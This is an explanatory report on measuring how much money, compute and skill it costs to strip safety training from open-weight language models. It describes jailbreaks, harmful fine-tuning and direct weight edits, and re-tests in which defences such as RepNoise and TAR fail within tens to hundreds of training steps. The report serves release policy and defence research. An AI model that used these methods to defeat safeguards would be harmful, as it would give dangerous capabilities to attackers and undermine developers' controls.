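# The Cost of Removing an AI Model's Safeguards as a Measure for Release Decisions

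## Safeguards, open weights and the idea of a removal cost

The removal cost of an AI model's safeguards is the minimum compute, money, time and skill an attacker needs to defeat them and still have a capable model. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests for help with weapons, computer intrusion and other dangerous work. Anyone who has a copy of a model can try to undo that training, and the effort this takes varies between models. If evaluators could measure this effort reliably, developers or regulators could base release decisions on it. It is still an open question whether they can, and how useful the measurement would be.

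A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let users reach these "hosted" models only through a website or a programming interface (an API). Others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. People often call these models open source, though most of their developers withhold the training data and code.

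The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Open weights give people without that money a model they can study, adapt to a minority language or run on their own machines, where sensitive data can stay. A rule that holds models back too readily would deny them these benefits. But open-weight models are also close to the most capable ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that they trailed hosted models in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

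### Kinds of safeguard

Refusal training comes late in a model's development. The model first learns from a vast body of text, in a stage called pre-training. The developer then trains it further on worked examples and on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more likely to produce answers that people rate well, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers also attack their own models with trick requests and train them to refuse those too. This later training changes how the model answers but leaves most of what it learned in pre-training intact, which helps explain why undoing the refusal training can cost so little.

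A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the pre-training text, on the reasoning that nobody can recover knowledge the model never had. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, rates this as one of the most durable defences available. In work cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leaving such material out was ten times more effective against hostile retraining than defences added after training.

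Filtering worked less well for OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the company filtered hazardous biology out of the training text for gpt-oss, its open-weight release of August 2025, and roughly halved several wider biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved in the same way. After both were trained to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology. Halving is a mild measure, though, and in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suspect that such details matter. In the studies they review, filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and less well on niche topics. It also doesn't help when a user gives the model dangerous documents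 while it works. Developers can also try to suppress knowledge after training, through methods known as unlearning, but Tse and colleagues report that these have tended to hide the knowledge rather than delete it.

Two other kinds of safeguard work outside the model's weights. A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. In account monitoring, the provider looks for patterns of abuse in how customers use the model and closes accounts. Some providers also check who their customers are.

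Neither of these safeguards is dependable once a model's weights are published. Whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to run the filter as well, and both Casper and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) call switching it off trivial. There are also no accounts to monitor, because no provider sits between the user and the model. The effects of refusal training and of gaps in the training data, however, are part of the weights and so are present in every downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is then the only mitigation still in effect, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether it withstands further training. Given their own account of data filtering, they could have counted it as a second remaining mitigation.

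### How safeguards fail

The simplest attack is a jailbreak, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply where it would normally refuse, such as a rephrased request or a harmful task split into harmless-looking pieces. Jailbreaks work on both hosted and open-weight models. One crowd-sourced effort described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The provider of a hosted model can watch for such inputs and patch the weakness, while the developer of an open-weight model can offer a patched version but cannot make anyone use it.

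Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Businesses routinely use it to adapt models to their own work, but it can also erode refusal training. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises an early experiment on OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples made both models answer a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds that the examples had not covered. This cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The researchers took the breadth of the effect as a sign that the training had uncovered existing behaviour rather than added new behaviour.

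In the same experiment, fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though by less. Some safeguards therefore fail without an attacker. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) distinguishes a "safety regime", in which the aim is to prevent accidents, from a "security regime", in which motivated attackers vary in skill and budget. Modest resistance may help a lot in the safety regime but very little in the security regime.

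Someone with the weights can also edit the model directly, without a training run. These edits change chosen weights or the activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer. The term "tampering" covers both fine-tuning and direct edits. Customers of a hosted model cannot make direct edits, and they can fine-tune it only if the provider sells that service. Even then, the provider can monitor the fine-tuning and withdraw access.

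Researchers measure the effort of tampering in several units. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic, and the total number of FLOPs measures how much computing a job takes. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which most models train and run. Multiplying GPU-hours by the hourly rental price gives a cost in money. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes. A training step is one round of adjustments to the weights, made after each batch of examples. These units can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. Five hundred training steps take far more computing on a very large model than on a small one, so two safeguards that withstand the same number of steps may take very different amounts of computing to defeat.

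### Release as the last point of control

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which by the time they wrote had more than three million downloads a month from a single website. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it but could not have withdrawn the copies people already had.

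*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Websites that host a model can take it down, which keeps many casual users away from it, but determined people can find a copy elsewhere. Licences can forbid harmful uses, but developers struggle to enforce them. The paper cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Tampered copies circulate as freely as the originals, so one competent attacker can strip a model's safeguards and pass the result to people who could not have done the work themselves. Only that attacker bears the removal cost.

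Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer can update the filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down as long as the weights stay private. Publishing the weights removes all four options. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American developer Thinking Machines describes its policy of releasing a model in stages, starting with API access for a limited group, then monitored access for the public, and possibly ending with open weights. Fine-tuning on the company's own servers can be an intermediate stage. The company can still reverse course at any stage before it releases the weights.

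Developers cannot strengthen the safeguards in copies of an open-weight model that have already been released, so they have to rely entirely on what they know on the day of release. Their estimate of removal cost has to hold for as long as the model remains dangerous, including against methods that nobody has yet invented. Few developers test with this in mind. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none.

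### The proposal and its rival

Casper and colleagues write that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any known safeguard, so practical defences "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". If that is right, models differ in how much data and training an attacker needs, which raises the question of how much is enough.

The proposal examined here would answer that question by measurement. Before release, evaluators would attack the model with increasing budgets and record the lowest-cost attack that removed the safeguards and left the model's abilities intact. The developer would publish the weights only if that cost exceeded a value fixed in advance. The next section discusses how to define the cost exactly. Parts of the idea have already appeared elsewhere. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) considers defence against an attacker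 with limited compute, for instance enough for 500 training steps. Thinking Machines lists "safeguard removability" as one of four factors that will affect its future releases, along with capability, accessibility and the readiness of society's defences, but gives no unit or threshold for it.

The scale has a natural upper limit. The 2024 paper assumes that no attacker will spend a significant fraction of the model's pre-training cost, since for that much they could train their own model without safeguards. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds that a rich enough attacker could instead rework another model, which would be cheaper. This second option matters more in practice. If a comparable open-weight model with weak safeguards is already available, the attacker will use it, and any resistance beyond the cost of switching adds no protection. The useful range of resistance can therefore be much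 smaller than the gap between the twenty cents of the Stanford experiment and the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading model.

The main alternative to measuring removal cost is to assume that the safeguards will be removed and judge the model by its worst-case capability, meaning what it can do in a dangerous field once it no longer refuses and someone has tuned it for that field. Wallace and colleagues make the case most plainly. Developers had been estimating harm by how often a model refused unsafe requests, and they argue that this has a key flaw, because it tests the released version, which determined attackers will modify. So they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, trained it further to be as good as they could make it at biology and at hacking, and measured the result. Thinking Machines holds that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight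 release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise asks for worst-case assessment under malicious fine-tuning. Supporters usually also assess the marginal risk of the release, which is the difference between this worst-case capability and what people can already get from existing models and tools.

Two hypothetical models show how a removal-cost rule differs from a worst-case rule. The first could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, but removing its safeguards would take a skilled team and several million dollars. A removal-cost rule might allow its release, while a worst-case rule would not. The second model's safeguards can be removed in an afternoon, but it has no dangerous capabilities even without them. A worst-case rule would allow its release, while a removal-cost rule applied on its own would block it needlessly. Any sensible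 removal-cost rule must therefore apply only to models with dangerous capabilities, which leaves the two rules in dispute over models like the first. Supporters of a removal-cost rule have to show that the safeguards could not be removed for less than several million dollars, that the cost will not fall to thousands within a year or two, and that the people able to pay are not the ones to worry about, or would not share the modified model. Supporters of a worst-case rule have to accept that it gives developers no credit for safeguards that would have stopped most attackers.

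The distinction between the two rules is less sharp for data filtering. If filtering works, it lowers the worst-case capability and raises the cost of restoring what is missing, so it counts in a model's favour under both. The worst-case approach also depends on a cost figure, because somebody must decide how much effort to put into the attack. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who still could not build a comparable model from scratch. The capability an attacker could get out of the model might rise or fall with that budget.

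## Turning safeguard removal into a number

Two competent evaluators can attack the same model and report very different removal costs, because they may disagree about when a safeguard counts as removed. A usable definition has to fix two levels in advance. One is the share of harmful requests that the altered model must answer, written τ (tau). The other is the share of its original general ability that it must keep, written κ (kappa), because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason is of little use to an attacker. The removal cost is then:

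> C(τ, κ) = the minimum, over all attacks, of the expected cost of raising harmful compliance to at least τ while general ability stays at or above κ

An attack here means a complete plan for removing the safeguards, including any repeated tries. Its cost is an average over many runs, because training involves chance and a plan that works once may fail the next time. Evaluators also have to put compute, time and skill on one scale, normally money, so that they can rank an attack that needs little compute and much skill against one that needs a lot of compute and little skill.

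Researchers have been working towards a definition like this since at least 2024. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), the defender sets the highest acceptable level of harmfulness. A model has "strong" resistance if no amount of training takes it past that level, and "weak" resistance if getting there takes more training than the attacker's budget allows. Strong resistance would mean an infinite removal cost. No known safeguard achieves strong resistance, so in practice removal cost measures weak resistance.

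*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* fixes the attacker's budget and measures how safe the model remains after the attack, whereas a removal cost is the budget needed to reach a fixed level of harm. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the definition above. It counts the training updates an attack needs to reach a set level of success, then takes the smallest count over a family of attacks. Evaluators can also limit how much ability the model may lose. Because the count is in updates, it leaves out any work the attacker does on the model before training starts, which must be added to get a compute cost.

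### How the answer moves

Suppose that a tester has tried three attacks on a model, with these invented results:

| Attack | Expected cost | Harmful requests answered | General ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | 60% | 97% |
| B | $50 | 90% | 85% |
| C | $400 | 92% | 98% |

If τ is 50% and κ is 95%, the removal cost is $20. Raising τ to 90% rules out attack A, and the cost rises to $400, the cost of attack C. If the tester then lowers κ to 80%, attack B qualifies and the cost drops to $50. A tester who hadn't thought of attack C would have found no attack that met the levels of 90% for τ and 95% for κ, and might have reported that the safeguards held.

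By this definition, raising τ can never lower the cost, since any attack that meets the higher level also meets the lower one. Practical estimates can behave differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak for a hosted model, meaning one that works on at least a fraction τ of the dangerous requests in a field. It sets τ at 75%, but when τ was varied between 60% and 90%, the estimated cost fell as τ rose. The estimate includes the attacker's own testing, and confirming a success rate near 100% takes fewer test requests than confirming one near the middle of the scale. The ranking of the models did not change, but a regulator comparing the dollar figures with a fixed threshold would need to know which τ was used.

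The choice of κ also affects the result. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) normally counts an attack only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Raising this limit to 20% increased the measured harmful compliance. With no limit, some models looked very harmful but may have been too damaged to help anyone. The result also depends on which test of ability the evaluator uses. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning barely changed models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but the quality of their written answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. The same attack could therefore pass a κ based on multiple-choice scores but fail one based on written answers.

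The measurement varies most with the set of attacks tried. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to an eight-billion-parameter model that had correctly answered 70% of a set of questions about hazardous biology. They then tried five attacks that change only the input and six that tamper with the model. After the unlearning method they rated best, the model scored 26%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. The strongest input attack raised this to 28%, so an evaluator who tried only input attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but the strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%.

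Even within one class of attack, details can change the amount of training needed to remove a safeguard severalfold. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports tests in which changing one training setting cut the number of steps needed to restore a model's suppressed knowledge from 120 to 20. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of a small language model without changing its outputs, and the training needed to undo its unlearning fell from 280 steps to 25. That comparison used a single run, but a similar rewriting also erased the apparent advantage of the much larger Deep Ignorance model, whose developers had filtered its training data. The rewriting needed no extra data or training, so it added almost nothing to the resources an attacker needs.

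### Why a measured cost is an upper bound

Suppose a tester tries twenty attacks and the cheapest one that works costs $5,000. The removal cost is defined as the minimum over every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented. It might be $5,000 or $50, but it cannot be more than $5,000. Any measurement of this kind therefore gives an upper bound on the removal cost.

Testing can therefore show that a model fails a release threshold, but not that it passes. If the threshold were $100,000, the $5,000 attack would be enough to fail the model. Finding no attack that worked for less than $1 million would not be enough to pass it, because an untried attack could still cost less than $100,000. Che and colleagues make the same point about harm, noting that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

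Published results on defences fit this. Hossain and colleagues, citing a review by Casper and colleagues, note that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers have found that the best defences resist several hundred. The outside testers got lower figures because they looked harder for an attack or had more reason to find one, not because they had a better definition of resistance.

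A low figure can mislead too, if the tester omits some costs or uses a poor test of success. Timm and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons questions would cost $102 on Grok 4.5, a hosted model from xAI. The estimate covers charges for using the model and assumes that the attacker already has the team's software for generating jailbreaks, so someone starting from nothing could spend more. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant but did not directly check whether they were correct.

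For two other hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team found no universal jailbreak in any field and reported the cost as "more than $14,200". This figure applies only to one method of searching one pool of jailbreaks. If a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker who searches as the team did will, with 95% confidence, have to spend at least that much. The pool left out jailbreaks that adapt to the model's replies, which the team describes as powerful but often more complex and expensive. An attacker who used one might spend more or less than $14,200. The test doesn't show which, so it doesn't provide the lower bound that a release decision needs.

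A true lower bound would need a proof covering every attack in some broad family, which Rosati and colleagues call a certificate. They show with a very small example that it isn't enough to prove that the released model contains no information about the dangerous subject. Their example is a "model" with one adjustable number, *a*, which receives an input *x* of either +1 or −1 and should output the same value. Its output is *a* times *x*. If the developer releases it with *a* = 0, it outputs 0 every time, and nobody can learn anything about the right answer from it. But one ordinary training step can move *a* from 0 to 1, after which every answer is correct. The example only rules out proofs that rest on information alone; removing information may well slow real attacks.

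Another idea is to make the model hard to train. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* presents a method that provably slows fine-tuning when nobody is trying to defeat it. It also proves that an attacker who knows enough can undo this method, and a broad class of similar ones, at a cost that grows only in proportion to the model's size. According to the paper, no existing method of resisting training came with a guarantee against determined attackers. Evaluators can search harder in the meantime, but Casper and colleagues consider an exhaustive search computationally prohibitive.

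### Counting failed attempts

An attack that works one time in ten costs more than its price per try. If each trial costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, the attacker needs 1/p trials on average. Adding the fixed labour F, which covers learning the method, preparing data and writing code, gives:

> expected cost = F + c/p

A hypothetical attacker needs 40 hours of preparation at $100 an hour, then pays $20 per trial, with a 10% chance of success each time. The expected cost is $4,000 + $20/0.1, or $4,200. A new safeguard that cuts the chance of success to 1% raises the second term from $200 to $2,000, so the total rises only 43%, to $6,000. For an attacker who follows someone else's instructions and needs only one hour of preparation, the same safeguard raises the cost sevenfold, from $300 to $2,100. The safeguard matters far more to the second attacker,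 but both still pay less than $10,000.

F is usually the hardest term to estimate because it depends on what the attacker already knows. Skill can also change p. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that 18 (1.8%) were universal in at least one field, compared with 231 (46%) of the 500 that experts helped assemble. If each trial cost the same, an expert would expect to spend about one twenty-sixth as much on trials as a random searcher, but the expert's time would add to F.

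Their full cost estimate similarly multiplies the price of a request by the number of jailbreaks the attacker tries and the number of requests used on each. Confirming that a jailbreak is reliable takes 103 requests under their standard settings, so a sensible attacker first tries each one on eight requests and drops it if it fails more than half. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in the cyber field, this attacker would spend an estimated $581, compared with $6,200 for one who ran the full check on every candidate. The estimate also corrects for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are likely to fail together, so they aren't ten independent trials.

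Some attackers will also succeed for less than the average cost. At a 10% chance per trial, someone who runs up to ten trials succeeds 65% of the time, and of a hundred people who try once, about ten succeed. With an open-weight model, any one who succeeds can publish the result. A threshold based on expected cost therefore needs a second figure, such as the budget at which an attacker has a 5% chance of success.

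### What the attacker gets for the money

Since a removal-cost rule makes sense only for dangerous models, evaluators also need to know what a model can do once its safeguards are gone. To estimate this, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built the Safety Gap Toolkit, which removes a model's safeguards and compares the model before and after. Ideally the comparison would use real questions about weapons, with expert answers, but the team knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be dangerous. They measure two things separately instead.

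The first measurement is accuracy on a published multiple-choice test whose questions are mostly harmless but require knowledge related to biological weapons. The toolkit records the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even when the model would have refused. The second measurement is compliance, the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers, as judged by an automated grader. The team multiplies the two to get what it calls "effective dangerous capability". The safety gap is the difference between this product before and after safeguard removal.

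These numbers are invented to show the calculation:

| | Accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 50% | 4% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Larger model | 80% | 4% | 90% | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The two models look almost equally safe with their safeguards on, but once the safeguards are removed, the larger model is considerably more dangerous because it contains more knowledge.

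Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Meta's Llama-3 models. Accuracy rose from around 55% for the model with one billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion, and removing the safeguards had little effect on accuracy. Compliance was mostly below 5% before removal and reached up to 95% afterwards. The product of accuracy and compliance stayed under 0.05 for all but one of the original models but grew with size for the altered models, so the gap between them widened. The same happened in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family. A developer who tested only the original models would have seen almost no increase in danger from the smallest to the largest.

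The measure is rough. Multiplying the two rates assumes that a model is as accurate on the dangerous questions as on the harmless ones that stand in for them. If it is less accurate on the dangerous ones, the product overstates the danger, as the team acknowledges. Guessing also inflates the product, since a model that picked answers at random would get about 25% of four-option questions right and, at 90% compliance, have a product above 0.2. Rescaling the accuracy so that guessing scores zero would change the Llama-3 range from 55–85% to 40–80%, so accuracy would rise more steeply with model size. The team tested only two ways of removing safeguards, and neither model family had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

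### From training steps to dollars

Most studies of tamper resistance report training steps. To convert steps into a dollar cost, an evaluator needs the number of tokens the attacker processes per step, the model's size, and the speed and price of the chips.

The usual estimate for the computing needed to train a model is:

> FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running one token through a model takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

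Consider an attack of 10,000 steps that processes 30,000 tokens per step, or 300 million tokens in all, on a model with 6.9 billion parameters:

- **Computing:** 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
- **Chip time:** at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a realistic speed for a high-end data-centre chip, this takes about 31,000 seconds, or roughly nine GPU-hours.
- **Money:** at a rental price of $2 an hour, the bill is about $17.

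The 500-step attack considered in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* is smaller still. On an eight-billion-parameter model, with the same 30,000 tokens per step, it would take about half an hour and cost a dollar. The computing an attack needs, as a share of the computing used in pre-training, doesn't depend on the model's size, because both amounts grow in proportion to it. If a developer pre-trained a model on one trillion tokens, an attack with 300 million tokens would use 0.03% of the original computing.

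Model size does affect the cost in dollars. Training on the same 300 million tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 500 GPU-hours and cost around $1,000. A model that large also doesn't fit on a single chip, so the attacker has to coordinate several, which takes more skill. Even with eight high-end chips, Dombrowski and colleagues could not use their standard procedure on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and had to set up a separate one for a compressed version. That extra work belongs in F, but the FLOP formula leaves it out.

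The formula also covers only the final, successful run. Hossain and colleagues searched nine classes of attack with 40 trials each, and 360 runs at $17 would come to about $6,000. An attacker would pay that much to repeat the search, but only $17 if they knew which run worked. A count of training steps is meaningless for attacks that edit the weights directly.

Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether obtaining suitable training data would slow an attacker much more than that. Making a safeguard last ten times as many steps is a technical advance, but if it raises the attacker's computing cost from $2 to $20, it will stop very few additional attackers.

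## What tamper-resistance tests have found

Hossain and colleagues built their benchmark, TamperBench, because earlier papers on defences each used their own attacks and scores, which made the results hard to compare. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added a defence against tampering.

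### A common test for 21 models

The test of a single model has five steps:

1. The evaluators score the model as released. For harmfulness, an automated grader reads its answers to dangerous requests and gives each a score from 0 to 1, depending on whether the answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. For general ability, the model answers 560 questions on knowledge and reasoning.
2. They attack the model in nine ways. Two of these fine-tune it on harmless data, as an ordinary business might, and six fine-tune it on harmful data. The ninth leaves the weights alone and disturbs the model's activations while it answers.
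3. For each kind of attack, a search program tries 40 combinations of settings.
4. The evaluators discard any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its ability score. A model that started at 45% must still score at least 40.5%.
5. They report the highest harmfulness score among the remaining trials.

This comes to 7,560 trials for the whole set. Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. These scores measure the quality of the answers as well as compliance, so 0.74 doesn't mean a model answered 74% of the requests. The models also had different scores before any tampering, and one Mistral model started at 0.64.

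A hybrid of fine-tuning and jailbreaking produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.81 and 0.82 for the two plain forms of harmful fine-tuning, so an attacker who knew only the plain methods would have done almost as well on average.

The defences made little difference. The original Llama model, on which all five defended versions were based, had a worst-case score of 0.88. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, lowered that score the most, by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the ability test, compared with about 45% for the original. Another defence, CRL, preserved the model's abilities and lowered the harm score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, which could help to prevent accidents. Its worst-case score under malicious attacks was 0.87, almost the same as with no defence.

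Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. On the two models that had been through post-training, four of the defences left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two other defences cut the Llama models' ability scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

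In a smaller set of trials, larger models were no harder to tamper with. Harmful fine-tuning brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion version, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller one. These scores don't account for the higher cost of training the larger models.

### Small changes that overturned two defences

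The 40 trials per attack address a weakness in earlier evaluations, which often ran an attack once or with only a few settings. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, showed how much this could matter by re-testing RepNoise and TAR, two defences that, according to their developers, withstood long fine-tuning attacks.

RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful material resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the same model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the training settings, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended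 one. An attacker could also make five runs and keep the most harmful model, for at most five times the cost of a single run.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced the second defence, TAR, and reported that it was tested against 28 attacks and resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The version that Qi and colleagues tested was meant to have unlearned hazardous biology, and it scored about 25% on a four-option test, no better than guessing. They repeated three attacks from the original study, in which two had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. They ran each attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before the defence. These attacks lasted 1,000 steps, a fifth of the length that TAR had reportedly withstood.

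Other small changes helped the attacker. Attacks on both defences became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with widely used software. An attack on TAR that had sometimes failed worked consistently with a slightly different training schedule. TAR's developers had already found that one common form of fine-tuning largely broke the defence, but they did not emphasise this in their claims.

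Evaluators could access the knowledge in an earlier version of TAR without any attack. The model scored 25% when they looked only at which answer letter it rated most likely, but above 45% when they asked the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. The developers then released a corrected version without this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It scored about 5% on a mathematics test, compared with 74% for the original model. It also complied with more harmful requests outside biology, 32% instead of 22% on one test.

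These side effects matter for how evaluators set κ, the share of general ability that an attacked model must keep. TamperBench measures the loss from the defended model's score. A defence that has ruined the model can therefore look resistant, because the attacker must preserve a score that was already low. A release test should also compare the defended model with the original. Otherwise, developers could raise the measured removal cost by releasing a worse model.

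### Claimed and re-tested resistance

Casper and colleagues find the same pattern across the field. In the comparison given earlier, Hossain and colleagues compare claims of thousands of steps with re-test results of several hundred, but the original review counts the claims in training examples. With 32 examples per batch, 10,000 examples take only about 310 steps, so the difference in units may explain some of the apparent gap. The gap is real for TAR, because its developers stated their claim in steps.

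Later re-tests produced even lower figures. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports how quickly fine-tuning restores hazardous biology knowledge to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model under various defences. Fine-tuning overcame nine defences applied after pre-training, including RepNoise and TAR, in fewer than 70 steps on average at the most effective fine-tuning setting tried. With TAR, the model scored only 31% after 510 steps at the gentlest setting, but 64% after about 66 steps at a more aggressive one.

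Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined what happens when the attacker trains for longer. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each protects against a limited version of the attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated training run. The developer has to choose this version before release, but the attacker decides afterwards how long to train, and enough training can move the model outside the range the defence covers.

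They then tested six of the defences on four models at three training speeds, 72 runs in all, and measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points in each run. Every defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on TamperBench's scale. On one Llama model at the highest speed, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

Some runs did not produce a model that was both harmful and capable. One defence kept one model's harmfulness low throughout, and in several other runs harmfulness rose only as general ability fell. But Zloczower and colleagues deliberately used a single fixed attack and changed little except its length, so the defences that worked might have failed against the wider search that Hossain and colleagues used.

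### Filtering before training

The defences discussed so far start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering instead. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document containing two or more terms from a list connected with biological threats. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless.

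Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions that listed no answer options.

They then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the post-training defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

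The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran in *Deep Ignorance* lasted 10,000 steps, and they describe the models as resistant up to that point. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) instead describes 10,000 steps as the most training needed to recover the lost performance. *Deep Ignorance* also has a table comparing its attacks with those in ten earlier papers. Its attacks used the most distinct examples and the most steps, but the table compares only how hard researchers tested their models, and the paper warns that such attacks are difficult to compare.

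O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. They argue that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of one of these attacks at about $50. The training text could be much harder to obtain. Creating the biology dataset used in the attack, along with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good data. If so, data accounts for nearly all of the cost of removing the safeguards, and a count of training steps leaves it out.

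That would be a more useful barrier than a few hours of computing, but an attacker who has collected the data can use it on every later model or pass it on. Rosati and colleagues also erased much of this model's apparent advantage without additional data, by rewriting its weights as described earlier.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model. This is a fair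 reply for a single abstract, but less convincing for a model that can search the literature and combine findings from many papers.

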